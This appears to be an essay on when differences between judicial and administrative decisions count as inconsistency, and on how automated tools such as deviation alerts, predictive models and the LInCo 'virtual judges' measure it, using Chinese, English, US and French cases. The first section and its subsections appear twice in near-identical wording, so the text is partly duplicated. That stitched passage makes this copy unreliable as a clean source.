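# Consistency and legitimate variation when AI systems standardize normative judgments

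## What does it mean to call two decisions inconsistent?

A normative judgment is a decision about what ought to be done or what someone deserves, such as a prison sentence, the removal of a post or the award of a benefit. Officials make many such judgments, and most people expect similar cases to have similar outcomes. Courts, online platforms and public agencies now use software that compares decisions and flags those that stand out. Some of the differences it finds are arbitrary, but others come from lawful choice, local authority or reasonable disagreement about values, and the two kinds can look the same in the software's output.

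Two thefts in China show the difficulty of defining inconsistency. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses them as an example of inconsistent decisions. In Region A, a defendant the paper calls Alice stole an iPhone worth 4,000 yuan in a snack bar. The court sentenced her to six months in prison and fined her 1,000 yuan. In Region G, Bob was working in a restaurant when he noticed a customer's jacket hanging on a stool. While nobody was watching, he took a Samsung phone, also worth 4,000 yuan, from the pocket. The court sentenced him to nine months in prison and fined him 4,000 yuan.

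Bob's prison term is one and a half times as long as Alice's, and his fine is four times hers, for stealing a phone of the same value. These differences alone do not show that the sentences are inconsistent. Someone also has to decide which facts make the two thefts alike, which body of decisions each sentence should match, and whether Region A and Region G should share one standard.

### Which facts make the cases alike

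Wang and colleagues consider the cases similar because of the defendants' behavior and the value of the phones. They concede that similarity between cases is hard to define, since an act of self-defence can make two cases very different even when their texts are similar.

Theft cases can also differ in ways that their summaries leave out. In 2013 China's highest court and highest prosecuting body issued a joint interpretation of theft law. Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013) lists the circumstances that call for tougher penalties, including an earlier criminal record for theft and a victim who is ill or disabled. The two case summaries mention neither. If Bob had stolen before and Alice had not, that might explain much of the apparent inconsistency.

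Bob's theft may also count as pickpocketing, which Chinese law treats as a separate category of theft with no minimum amount. The 2013 interpretation defines it as stealing what a person carries in a public place or on public transport, and lawyers could disagree about whether the man in the restaurant was carrying a phone that was in a jacket hung on a stool. Xiong (2015) sets out the dispute in *盗窃罪法益*, a study of the interests that theft law protects. The official view covers things the owner has put down within reach, close enough to touch and check at any moment, while a rival view covers only things in close contact with the body. Xiong takes the narrower view, arguing that a thief who reaches into someone's clothing threatens the person as well as the property. Whether Alice was a pickpocket is unknown, because the summary doesn't include where the iPhone lay. The label would not change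 whether either of them was guilty, since 4,000 yuan is enough for a conviction, but a judge could reasonably think one kind of theft worse than the other.

*A Review of Consistency in Sentencing* (Poppleton, Wedlock and colleagues, 2021) cites one count of 229 factors that bear on sentences and another of 292. The summaries of the two phone thefts contain perhaps half a dozen. A comparison that leaves out facts with a proper bearing on the sentence will tend to overstate inconsistency, a problem that researchers call omitted relevant variables. The review describes a 2018 study of English and Welsh courts in which sentences at first seemed harsher where more Muslims lived nearby. The association disappeared once the researchers accounted more fully for the details of the cases. One study can't show that every difference between courts would disappear in this way, but it does give us reason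 not to conclude much from two short summaries.

### Which decisions to compare

A criminal sentence is consistent or inconsistent only relative to something else. A software tool compares each new decision with its reference pool, the set of past decisions it uses for comparison.

China's own rules show how much depends on the choice. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases before deciding certain cases, such as those where the relevant principles are unclear. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2020), a case is "similar" if its basic facts, main points of dispute or legal issues resemble those of the pending case. Judges search in a fixed order, starting with the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, which they should follow or at least address. They then search that court's model cases and other judgments, then decisions of the provincial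 high court, and finally those of the next higher court and their own court. A judge who finds a match at one level need not go on to the next.

Suppose a judge in Region G followed that order with Bob's file and found nothing suitable from the Supreme People's Court. The judge would next search the decisions of Region G's own high court, and then those of more local courts. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) describes the last tier as courts "in the jurisdiction in question". The judge would never find Alice's six-month sentence. If courts in Region G usually give nine months for a phone of this value, and courts in Region A usually give six, then each sentence is consistent with its own pool. The two are inconsistent only if one puts both regions into a single pool, as Wang and colleagues do.

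The rules also give priority to decisions from the past three years, except for guiding cases. If Region G had moved from six months to nine a few years ago, its six-month sentences would gradually drop out of the comparison, and nine months would become the norm against which a lighter sentence looked odd.

### Whether one standard should govern both places

Pooling both regions makes sense if both ought to follow one standard. Wang and colleagues say they should, because in their account Chinese criminal law calls for uniform judgments across the country. They treat the regional differences they find as faults to be removed, without having established what caused them. They list possible causes, including local economic conditions, levels of education and public opinion, but leave the study of those causes to future work.

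Some of those causes could also justify different decisions. The 2013 interpretation raised the general threshold for criminal theft from 500 to 1,000 yuan because incomes had grown. Official figures reported by Xinhua put 2012 disposable income per head at 23,903 yuan in the cities and 7,724 yuan in the countryside, so a phone worth 4,000 yuan would cost an average city dweller two months' income and an average villager more than six. If punishment should reflect what the victim lost, two thefts of the same value can do quite different harm. Chinese law already allows for this to some extent by letting provinces set their own thresholds, and Jilin chose 2,000 yuan (Hao and Ma, 2015).

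One reasonable reply is that a threshold determines when theft becomes a crime, not how long a thief should spend in prison, and that a month in prison takes a month of someone's life in either region. Alice and Bob are also subject to the same national code. I doubt that any amount of sentencing data could settle this disagreement, because it is about what equal treatment requires.

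## What does it mean to call two decisions inconsistent?

A normative judgment is a decision about what ought to be done or what someone deserves, such as a prison sentence, the removal of a post or the award of a benefit. Officials make many such judgments, and most people expect similar cases to have similar outcomes. Courts, online platforms and public agencies now use software that compares decisions and flags outliers. Some of the differences it finds have no good explanation, but others come from lawful choice, local authority or reasonable disagreement about values, and the two kinds can look the same on a screen.

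Two thefts from China show the difficulty of defining inconsistency. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives them as an example of inconsistent decisions. In Region A, a defendant the paper calls Alice stole an iPhone worth 4,000 yuan in a snack bar. The court gave her six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan. In Region G, Bob was working in a restaurant when he noticed a customer's jacket hanging on a stool. While no one was looking, he took a Samsung phone, also worth 4,000 yuan, from the pocket. He got nine months in prison and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

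Bob's prison term is 50% longer than Alice's and his fine is four times hers, though they stole phones of the same value. These figures alone do not justify calling the sentences inconsistent. Someone must also decide which facts make the two thefts alike, which body of decisions each sentence should match, and whether Region A and Region G should share one standard.

### Which facts make the cases alike

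Wang and colleagues judge the cases similar based on the defendants' behavior and the value of the phones. They also concede that similarity is hard to define, because an act of self-defence can make two cases very different even when their texts read much the same.

Summaries of theft cases can also leave out relevant differences. In 2013 China's highest court and its highest prosecuting body issued a joint interpretation of theft law. Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013) lists circumstances that call for tougher penalties, including an earlier criminal record for theft and a victim who is ill or disabled. The two case summaries mention neither. If Bob had stolen before and Alice had not, that might explain much of the puzzle.

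Chinese law treats pickpocketing as a separate category of theft with no minimum amount, and the 2013 interpretation defines it as stealing what a person carries in a public place or on public transport. Lawyers may disagree about whether the man in the restaurant was "carrying" the phone in the jacket hung on a stool, and so about whether Bob was a pickpocket or an ordinary thief. Xiong (2015), in *盗窃罪法益*, a study of the interests that theft law protects, describes two views. The official view includes things the owner has put down within reach, close enough to touch and check at any moment. The other includes only things in close contact with the body. Xiong takes the narrower view because a thief who intrudes on someone's body space threatens the person as well as the property. Alice's theft can't be classified because the summary leaves out where the iPhone lay. The label would probably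 not change whether either of them was guilty, since 4,000 yuan is well above the general threshold, but a judge could reasonably think one kind of theft worse than the other.

*A Review of Consistency in Sentencing* (Poppleton, Wedlock and colleagues, 2021) cites one count of 229 factors that bear on sentences and another of 292. The summaries of the phone thefts contain perhaps half a dozen. A comparison that leaves out facts that properly bear on the sentence can overstate inconsistency, a problem that researchers call omitted relevant variables. The review describes a 2018 study of courts in England and Wales in which sentences at first seemed harsher where more Muslims lived nearby. The association disappeared once the researchers took fuller account of the cases themselves. That is one study, and other differences between courts may well remain after a similar analysis. Still, it is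 a reason not to conclude much from two short summaries of phone thefts.

### Which decisions to compare

Whether a criminal sentence is consistent depends on what it is compared with. A software tool compares each new sentence with a set of past decisions, called its reference pool.

In July 2020, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases before deciding certain matters, for instance where the relevant principles are unclear. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2020), a case is "similar" if its basic facts, focal points of dispute or legal issues resemble those of the pending case. Judges search first among the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, to which they should refer, then among that court's model cases and other judgments, then among decisions of the provincial high court, and last among those of the next higher court and their own court.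 They can stop at the first level where they find a match.

Suppose a judge in Region G followed that order for Bob's case and found nothing suitable from the Supreme People's Court. The judge would next search the decisions of Region G's own high court, and then those of more local courts; the Supreme People’s Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020) describes the last tier as courts "in the jurisdiction in question". Alice's six-month sentence would never come up. If courts in Region G usually give nine months for a phone of this value, and courts in Region A usually give six, then each sentence is consistent with its own pool. The inconsistency appears only when someone pools the two regions, as Wang and colleagues do.

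The rules also prefer decisions from the past three years, except for guiding cases. If Region G had raised its usual sentence from six months to nine a few years ago, the older sentences would gradually drop out of the comparison, and a new six-month sentence would start to look unusual.

### Whether one standard should govern both places

In Wang and colleagues' account, Chinese criminal law calls for uniform judgments across the country, and they treat the regional differences they find as a fault to be removed. But they make this judgment before finding out what caused the differences. They list local economic conditions, levels of education and public opinion among the possible causes, and leave the study of those causes to future work.

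Some of those causes could also be good reasons to decide differently. The 2013 interpretation doubled the general threshold for criminal theft from 500 to 1,000 yuan to keep up with economic growth. Xinhua reported official figures for 2012 disposable income per head of 23,903 yuan in the cities and 7,724 yuan in the countryside. A phone worth 4,000 yuan would therefore cost an average city dweller two months' income and an average villager more than six. If punishment should reflect what the victim lost, thefts of the same value can do quite different amounts of harm. Chinese law already allows some local variation in the threshold; Jilin Province chose 2,000 yuan (Hao and Ma, 2015).

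A reasonable reply is that a threshold settles when theft becomes a crime, not how long a thief should spend in prison, and that a month in prison takes a month of someone's life in either region. Alice and Bob are also subject to the same national code. More sentencing data would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what equal treatment requires.

After riots in England in August 2011, a senior judge in Manchester set a precedent for punishing riot cases more severely. Poppleton and colleagues report that the probability of prison for commercial burglary at Manchester's Crown Court rose from 47 to 84 per cent, with a number of legal factors held constant, while in Norwich it fell from 49 to 45 per cent. England had no national guidance on offences during public disorder at the time. Software would find that gap at once, but whether Manchester's judges could properly respond to the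 disorder in this way, or should have sentenced as Norwich's judges did, depends on what sentencing is for and who has the authority to decide.

### Outcome, approach and discretion

People who argue about consistency often mean different things by it. Consistency of outcome means that similar cases get the same or nearly the same result. Consistency of approach means that decision-makers apply the same principles and procedure to similar cases, though the results may differ. The Sentencing Council, which writes the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, promotes consistency of approach. Under its guidelines, a judge usually chooses a starting point based on the offender's culpability and the harm done, then considers aggravating and mitigating factors to reach a final sentence.

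Alice's and Bob's sentences differ in outcome by three months and 3,000 yuan, but nobody can tell whether the judges differed in approach. Both may have started from the value of the phone and adjusted for the defendant's record and any confession, in which case their approach was consistent even though their sentences differed. Two judges could also agree on six months when one had weighed the harm and the other had copied the sentence from the previous case. Poppleton and colleagues raise the possibility that a guideline increases the spread of sentences, because it prompts judges to consider facts they used to ignore. A tool that measured only outcomes would then report a decline in consistency when the judges' method had improved.

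Discretion is the authority to choose among several answers that the rules permit. China's criminal code, as summarized by China Justice Observer, allows up to three years in prison for pickpocketing or for stealing a "relatively large amount", or one of two lighter measures, criminal detention or public surveillance, with a possible fine. Terms of six and nine months both fall in the lowest quarter of the prison range. Legal theorists dispute how free such a choice is, but neither term is unlawful on its face.

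A difference between decisions is legitimate variation when both a relevant reason and a proper authority can justify it. It is unwarranted disparity when the cases are similar and no such reason or authority justifies it. If Bob got three extra months because of an earlier theft, the difference is legitimate, since his record is a relevant reason and the national interpretation authorizes the judge to act on it. If he got them because his hearing came late on a crowded day, they would be unwarranted. Poppleton and colleagues list time of day and caseload among the "non-legal" factors that ought not to affect a sentence. A harder case is a judge in Region G who adds three months because thefts from restaurants have become common there. That is a recognizable kind of reason, but whether the judge has the authority to act on it depends on how much the code leaves to the regions.

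Equal treatment can also be a mistake. Poppleton and colleagues repeat a story from the criminologist Anthony Bottoms about a father who wanted to be scrupulously fair to his three daughters. The eldest, at five, no longer spilled her food, but he made her wear a bib because her younger sisters still needed theirs. She still remembered the injustice in her eighties. Similarly, if Bob had a criminal record and Alice had none, giving them identical sentences might have been unfair.

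### Consistency is not correctness

A court could make Alice's and Bob's sentences consistent by raising hers from six months to nine, cutting his from nine to six, or sending both to prison for three years. Consistency gives no reason to prefer any of these changes. If six months was right for Alice, raising her sentence to match Bob's would replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

The Sentencing Council's *Consistency in sentencing* describes a world without inconsistency as one in which sentences for the same facts converge on a central, "correct" point. It adds that when the spread is lopsided, it is unclear whether that point should be the mean, the median or the mode. Suppose five judges would give the same thief 5, 5, 6, 8 and 16 months. The mean is 8 months, the median is 6 and the mode, or most common sentence, is 5, so a tool that moved every sentence to the center would produce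 a different punishment depending on which statistic its designers had chosen.

The center of a set of decisions may also be wrong by any standard. If every court in a country misread the word "carried" in the pickpocketing statute and punished thefts from nearby jackets as pickpocketing, their sentences could match to the day, and comparing them would not reveal the error. To find it, someone would have to consult the statute or argue about what such a thief deserves.

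### Pluralism is not relativism

Suppose now that both judges knew all the facts and used the same procedure, but one gave more weight to mercy toward a petty thief and the other to the security of people who eat in restaurants. Must one of them be mistaken?

A value pluralist can answer no. Value pluralism is the view that several basic values are real, can conflict and have no single correct ranking for every case. Its opponents, monists, hold that one ultimate value underlies the rest. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern statement of pluralism and used mercy and justice as one example of values that conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* interprets him as holding that there is no common measure for comparing two such values in the abstract, and that no value always comes first. On this view, many cases have no single right answer. Pluralists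 also point to regret: a judge who rightly chooses nine months may still regret the mercy that the sentence left out, which would be strange if the judge had simply chosen more of a single good.

None of this makes every answer acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) says that pluralism does not entail relativism or treat all value systems as equally true, and Weinstock's *Moral pluralism* (1998) adds that pluralists accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value. Six months and nine months may each be a defensible balance between mercy and security, but a longer sentence given because the judge disliked Bob's accent is not a balance between values at all. A life sentence for taking a phone would give no weight to mercy or proportion, and a pluralist can call it wrong without first ranking every value.

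Critics including Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano have long thought that Berlin's pluralism collapses into relativism. Berlin compared the relativist to someone who likes coffee white and cannot understand a person who likes it black. Pluralists, he said, can understand values they do not put first. The comparison is weak, according to the encyclopedia's entry on Berlin, because people who take their coffee white understand the other preference perfectly well. His appeal to a common core of human values is a better defense, because that core gives people a basis for criticizing one another's choices. The boundary of that core is open to argument, as are the boundaries of most useful concepts.

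Pluralism also doesn't settle the dispute between the regions, because accepting several answers leaves open who gets to choose among them and whether everyone must then make the same choice. A pluralist who thinks both sentences are defensible may still want the country to pick one and apply it everywhere, since equal treatment is itself a value, while another may prefer to let each region choose.

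### Comparison by software

Designers of consistency software have to take a position on all this, whether or not they mean to. China's Supreme People's Court hopes to use AI to reach "similar judgments for similar cases" (Du, 2019, *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*). Online platforms may compare decisions to remove posts, and public agencies may compare decisions to refuse benefits. In each setting, someone chooses which facts make cases alike, which decisions to compare them against, and how widely the standard applies, often long before an official sees a warning. The central question is whether such tools can expose unjustifiable differences between decisions without also reducing justifiable ones. Developers of AI models face this question on a larger scale when they train one model to a single standard for use by people who disagree about values.

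## How do automated tools pick out inconsistent decisions?

A tool that flags inconsistent decisions needs an estimate of how a case would normally have ended. It can look up similar past cases, predict the result with a statistical model, or train a separate model on each group of decision-makers and compare the models' predictions. These methods fail in different ways, and all of them measure consistency of outcome rather than approach.

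### Looking up similar cases

Similar-case retrieval software finds past decisions that resemble the case at hand. A designer can use it to build a deviation alert, which warns when a draft decision departs from what the software finds in similar cases or predicts. The designer first turns each case into a row of recorded facts, such as the value stolen, the defendant's age and the number of earlier convictions. The software then computes the distance between the new case and every case in the reference pool, keeps the nearest 20, say, and takes their median sentence as typical. If the draft sentence is too far from the median, the software issues an alert. The Diplomat (2019) describes a version in some Chinese courts that warns a judge's superiors when a sentence differs significantly from those in similar cases.

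The hard part is choosing how to measure the distance between cases. Defendants' ages vary by decades and the value of stolen goods by thousands of yuan, so without rescaling, differences in money would outweigh everything else. The designer also has to decide how much each fact counts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, a study of bail decisions in Texas, gave extra weight to the type of offence and the defendant's age, among other variables. Changing the weight on age can change which cases are nearest. Suppose a 19-year-old with no record steals a phone and the judge drafts a sentence of eight months. If age counts heavily, the nearest cases might be those of other teenagers, with a median sentence of four months, making the draft twice the median. The median might be six months if age is ignored, and the draft would then be only a third above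 it.

Wang and colleagues, whose study of Chinese sentencing supplied the two phone thefts, decided against this method because similarity is hard to define and the computing time is too long. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases, so seven regions with 5,000 cases each would give about 600 million pairs. Computing time is a fair objection to auditing a whole court system this way, but an alert on one new sentence needs only 35,000 comparisons.

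Matching the typical result can also be a poor sign of good judging. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) gave each immigration judge a "cohort consistency" score. The average score was 0.79, and judges with higher scores tended to grant asylum less often (correlation −0.82). Arithmetic may explain part of this. If most applications are refused, a judge who refuses nearly everyone will nearly always match the typical result, even without reading the files carefully. A judge who uses facts missing from the database to separate strong claims from weak ones will look inconsistent.

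### Predicting the result

A predictive model replaces the handful of neighbors with a formula fitted to the whole reference pool. The model estimates the result of a case from its facts. Statisticians call the gap between the actual result and the estimate the residual, and a tool can flag the decisions with the largest residuals.

*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) describes such a scheme for the US federal courts of appeals, where panels of three judges review decisions by lower courts and agencies. The caseload of these courts rose by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010, and when Copus wrote, the wider court was rehearing only 0.19% of decisions. The scheme uses a model to estimate how often the court has reversed similar cases, based on inputs that include the subject matter, the lower court's decision, the identity of the lower-court judge and the text of the briefs.

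Suppose the estimated chance of reversal is 5%. If the panel upholds the lower court, the residual is 5 percentage points and nothing happens. If the panel reverses, the residual is 95 points, and Copus proposes that the court send the decision to judges outside the panel, who could comment on it or consider it for a rehearing.

When the estimate is 50%, the residual is 50 points whatever the panel decides. Copus thinks such cases signal unsettled law and so give the court good opportunities to develop it. But Chen suggests in *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* that where a model predicts decisions poorly, the facts may not sway the judge strongly either way, which leaves more room for influences unrelated to the law. A court would want to clarify the rules in the first situation and monitor its judges in the second, and it can't tell from the 50% estimate which situation it is in.

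*Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) treats the model's prediction as an estimate of the share of judges who would have disagreed with a decision. This interpretation holds only if the model's inputs include what the judges relied on. An estimate of 5% means that about 5% of past cases with similar records ended in reversal, and every judge might have reversed those same cases because of facts missing from the records. Laqueur and Copus would use the model only to choose decisions for human review, which limits the harm from a bad estimate.

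For prison sentences, the residual is measured in months, and its usual size limits which inconsistencies an alert can find. The most accurate theft model that Wang and colleagues tested was off by five months on average, while the two phone thieves' sentences differed by three months. The average probably includes some serious thefts with long sentences, so errors on petty thefts may well be smaller. Even so, a tool with this accuracy could not easily show that either sentence was odd.

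### One alert for two regions

In an invented example, a tool pools theft cases from two regions with different sentencing practices. Region A supplies 90% of the cases, with an average sentence of 6 months, and Region G supplies the other 10%, with an average of 9 months. Within each region, sentences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 month. The tool flags any sentence more than two standard deviations from the pool's mean.

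The pooled mean is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3 months. The pooled variance is the variance within each region, 1, plus the variance between the regions, 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 2.7² = 0.81. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √1.81, or about 1.35 months, and the tool flags sentences below 3.6 months or above 9.0.

Since Region G's average is 9 months, the tool flags about half of its ordinary sentences, compared with about 1% of Region A's. If 100 of 1,000 sentences come from Region G and 900 from Region A, the tool produces roughly 50 alerts for Region G and 9 for Region A. Region G has a tenth of the cases but gets about 85% of the alerts, nearly all of them for severity.

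The same tool does not flag a theft sentence of 8.9 months in Region A, although this is almost 50% longer than the usual term there. The sentence is 2.9 standard deviations above the region's average, and fewer than one in 500 would be as long.

If each region had a separate pool, the tool would flag about 5% of the sentences in each, including the 8.9-month sentence, but the three-month gap between the regions would never trigger an alert. A predictive model has the same problem. If region is not an input, the model behaves much like the pooled alert, and if it is, the model treats the gap as normal.

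### Virtual judges

Wang and colleagues measured differences in sentencing between regions by training a model on each region's past cases, then using these "virtual judges" to sentence the same test cases. Their Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, or LInCo, is the average disagreement among the virtual judges. The best way to measure the gap would be to give real judges in each region the same case files and compare their sentences, but Wang and colleagues thought this unrealistic.

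Let f_i(c) be the prison term in months that virtual judge i predicts for case c. The first step puts the predictions on a common scale, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the real sentences in the test group:

F_i(c) = (f_i(c) − μ) / σ

The disagreement on case c is the standard deviation of these scaled predictions across all K virtual judges, where F̄(c) is their average:

S_c = √[ (1/K) × Σ_i (F_i(c) − F̄(c))² ]

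LInCo is the mean disagreement over all N test cases:

LInCo = (1/N) × Σ_c S_c

If the virtual judges agree on every case, LInCo is zero. Suppose instead that three of them give a thief 6, 8 and 10 months, in a test group where real sentences average 8 months with a standard deviation of 4. The scaled predictions are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the disagreement is about 0.41, or roughly four-tenths of the standard deviation of real sentences.

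Wang and colleagues took 5,000 theft cases from each of seven unnamed provincial-level regions in a collection of 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, and held back a fifth for testing. Their virtual judges were neural networks that predict a prison term from a written description of the facts. LInCo was 0.376 for theft. Across nine crimes, it ranged from 0.274 for intentional injury to 0.870 for providing venues for drug users.

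They then took theft cases from only one region, split them at random into seven groups and repeated the procedure. Judges in that region may well have disagreed with one another, but a random split spreads their habits evenly over the groups, so a perfect method would give a figure close to zero. The result was 0.262. Most of this must be the method's own error, since networks trained on different samples make different predictions even when all the sentences come from the same courts.

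How much of the 0.376 reflects real differences between regions depends on how the error combines with them. Simply subtracting the error leaves 0.114, less than a third. If the error is independent of the regional differences, their squares roughly add up instead, and the regional part would be nearer 0.27. The evidence is clearer for other crimes. For traffic offences, LInCo was 0.553 across regions and only 0.127 within one, which is hard to explain without some real difference between regions.

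A simulation by the same researchers gives more reason to doubt the theft figure. They made seven copies of a set of theft cases, with the same sentences in each copy, so the true inconsistency was zero. LInCo returned 0.325. When they changed the sentences so that the copies ranged from about 10% more lenient to 10% harsher, the result was still 0.325. With a range of about 30% either way, it reached 0.372, close to the figure for the real regions. Wang and colleagues stress that LInCo rose with the inconsistency they had built in, with correlations above 0.94. That is good evidence that LInCo can detect large differences, but it does not rule out that its values are always too high.

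The number of virtual judges also affects the measured inconsistency. Wang and colleagues conclude that gender causes much less inconsistency than region, with theft figures of 0.220 for gender and 0.376 for region. But they used two virtual judges for gender and seven for region. In the simulation with identical sentences, two virtual judges gave 0.200 and seven gave 0.325. Most of the apparent gap in theft cases could therefore come from the different numbers of judges.

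### Training the models to agree

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove regional differences from their models through adversarial training. One network converts each case into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the case's region from those numbers. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer predict the region well. The researchers then built the seven virtual judges on top of the first network.

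With BERT, a widely used language model, adversarial training lowered LInCo for theft from 0.305 to 0.175, but it also raised the average error in predicted sentences from 5.48 to 7.76 months. Predictions became less accurate with all four kinds of network tested, for both theft and intentional injury.

They find the loss of accuracy understandable, because the real sentences differ by region and a model without regional information can't reproduce those differences. The loss doesn't show whether the missing information was a local prejudice or a lawful local policy, and some of it may have been neither. For example, if thefts from restaurants are more common in Region G, the location of a theft helps to identify the region, so adversarial training will tend to remove that information even if it properly bears on the sentence.

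A milder approach worked better. The researchers trained one network on cases from all seven regions, without trying to hide the region, and fitted only the last layer separately for each. This lowered LInCo in all eight combinations and improved the fit in six. For the network in their main experiment, LInCo for theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056 and the average error fell from 6.74 to 5.18 months, although the courts' sentences were the same. Sharing most of a network leaves the virtual judges less room to differ, so LInCo was likely to fall somewhat anyway. But the better fit suggests that much of the original disagreement arose because each model had too few cases to learn from, so 0.376 should not be treated as a measure of Chinese courts alone.

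### Modeling one judge at a time

A group can be as small as one judge. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) applied the virtual-judge idea to French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists considerations for these cases without ranking them, so judges have wide discretion. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. A language model extracted facts from the judgments, such as what each parent had asked for and whether either had a history of abuse. Simpler models then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, live with the father or alternate between them.

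Thirteen judges had more than 300 rulings each. Zambrano trained a specialist model on each judge's rulings and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges, then compared the models on rulings held back from training. On their own judge's cases, the specialist models did better than the general model for all 13 judges with one algorithm and for 9 of the 13 with each of two others, although the general model was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings. The specialist models usually did worse on other judges' cases.

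This is decent evidence that individual judges have their own habits, but the test sets were small, at 62 to 165 rulings per judge. The best specialist got 60 of 63 rulings right and scored 92.85 on a scale that weights the three outcomes equally. In a second run, with a different mix of outcomes in the training data, it got 57 right and scored 86.54.

Another concern is that Zambrano does not report keeping siblings' rulings together when dividing the data into training and test sets, even though many cases involved more than one child. If a specialist model was trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, it had an advantage that the general model lacked.

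Wang and colleagues see a defect to correct, while Zambrano sees a stable feature of how individual judges work. Being able to predict a judge's decisions isn't enough to show which view is right in a given case. A judge who always tried to keep children at the same school and one who always distrusted fathers would both be easy to model.

Manchanda and colleagues asked whether a short set of rules could reproduce a judge's decisions. Their data covered 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying bail, and a secured bond, which requires money.

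For each magistrate, the researchers generated many decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions about the defendant and the charge. They kept all the trees that fitted nearly as well as the best one. Then they set aside the decisions that none of the magistrate's trees predicted correctly, about 18% of the total. On the remaining cases, a tree with at most five levels of questions reproduced at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These results overstate how closely magistrates follow simple rules, because the researchers had already removed the cases that the rules could not explain.

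Different magistrates seemed to follow different rules. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time. The researchers also matched similar cases, using the weighted distance described earlier. The results agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases, but only about 55% of the time when two different magistrates had decided them.

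Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, but chance agreement need not be 50%. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the full set of cases, so two cases drawn from it at random would have the same outcome about 71% of the time. For agreement to fall to 55%, the matched cases must have had a different mix of outcomes, or some magistrates must have refused far more often than others. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence that it matters which magistrate hears a case. Even that gap may be too wide, because the researchers had removed many decisions in which magistrates departed from their own usual pattern.

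### Facts missing from the record

Manchanda and colleagues set aside decisions of the kind that a deviation alert would flag. They read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors. On one form, someone had ticked more than one type of bond, and the dataset recorded a release even though the magistrate had written reasons against it. Other decisions depended on events outside the county. One defendant had missed court while in custody elsewhere, which the magistrate knew but the database did not show.

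In other cases the database had no field for the fact that mattered. Two men were accused of the same class of family assault. One allegedly slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. The other allegedly punched his wife repeatedly and hit a three-month-old child, and the magistrate denied him a personal bond. Software that had only the charge and the defendant's record could classify these as similar cases with inconsistent results.

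Missing facts can produce false flags. Suppose that 80% of assaults are minor and 20% are grave, and that every magistrate releases defendants in minor cases and detains them in grave ones, so their decisions are perfectly consistent. If the database records only the charge, a model will predict release for everyone and flag the 20% who were detained. More data of this kind won't help, because it would only make the 80% figure more precise. The model would also never flag a magistrate who released everyone regardless of how grave the assault was.

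French judges in these disputes may rule only on what the parents have asked for. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the data, the general model's score fell from 79 to 61 with one of the algorithms. Software without the requests could flag a judge for not ordering an arrangement that neither parent had sought.

The check of 100 flagged Texas decisions found no arbitrary ones, but even if the sample was random, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 3% among all flagged decisions. People who look for an unusual detail in a bail form will also often find one, and a magistrate may write down a reason that had little to do with the decision. A stronger test would mix in forms from decisions that the trees predicted correctly and ask readers to look for unusual details without knowing which forms were which. Still, the clerical errors and out-of-county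 records are hard to dismiss, and they support Laqueur and Copus's plan to have people review what the software flags. A reviewer can read the whole file, while the software has only the recorded fields.

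## Why is unexplained variation between judges a problem?

Marvin Frankel became a US federal judge in November 1965 and had to sentence someone within a week or two. Frankel (1986) recalls that he had no special knowledge of sentencing and that almost none of his colleagues were better prepared. For bank robbery, a judge could choose anything from no prison time to 25 years. Judges had more rules to follow, he noted, when they set damages for a bent fender or a spoiled shipment of potatoes. He soon concluded that the sentence depended less on the crime or the defendant than on the judge. In his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, he called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" for a society that professes devotion to the rule of law.

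Frankel proposed a commission that would write guidelines giving approximate weights to the facts about each offender, so that the weights would stop varying with judges' tastes. Bank robbers could still get different sentences from one another. His proposal is mainly a demand for consistency of approach, though it should also make outcomes more consistent. Congress created such a commission in 1984, and its guidelines applied to federal crimes committed after 1 November 1987.

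### What a defendant can complain of

Suppose two men with the same record rob similar banks in the same way. They go before different judges in the same courthouse, and one gets three years while the other gets eight. Equality before the law requires the state to name some difference between the men that accounts for the extra five years, and being assigned different judges doesn't count as one.

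Having the same chance of drawing the lenient judge doesn't mean the two robbers were treated equally. A lottery is a fair way to allocate something that people have equal claims to and can't share, such as a donated kidney. But the court could have given both robbers the same term, and a sentence should depend on what the offender did. If a judge openly rolled a die to decide how many years to add, most people would call it lawless, even though every defendant would face the same odds.

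Unexplained variation also makes the law hard to predict. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) quotes Frankel's complaint that most federal defendants could not tell whether they would get probation or years in prison. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty needs at least a rough idea of the likely sentence. Predictability isn't enough, though, since a system that gave every thief 20 years would be predictable but unjust.

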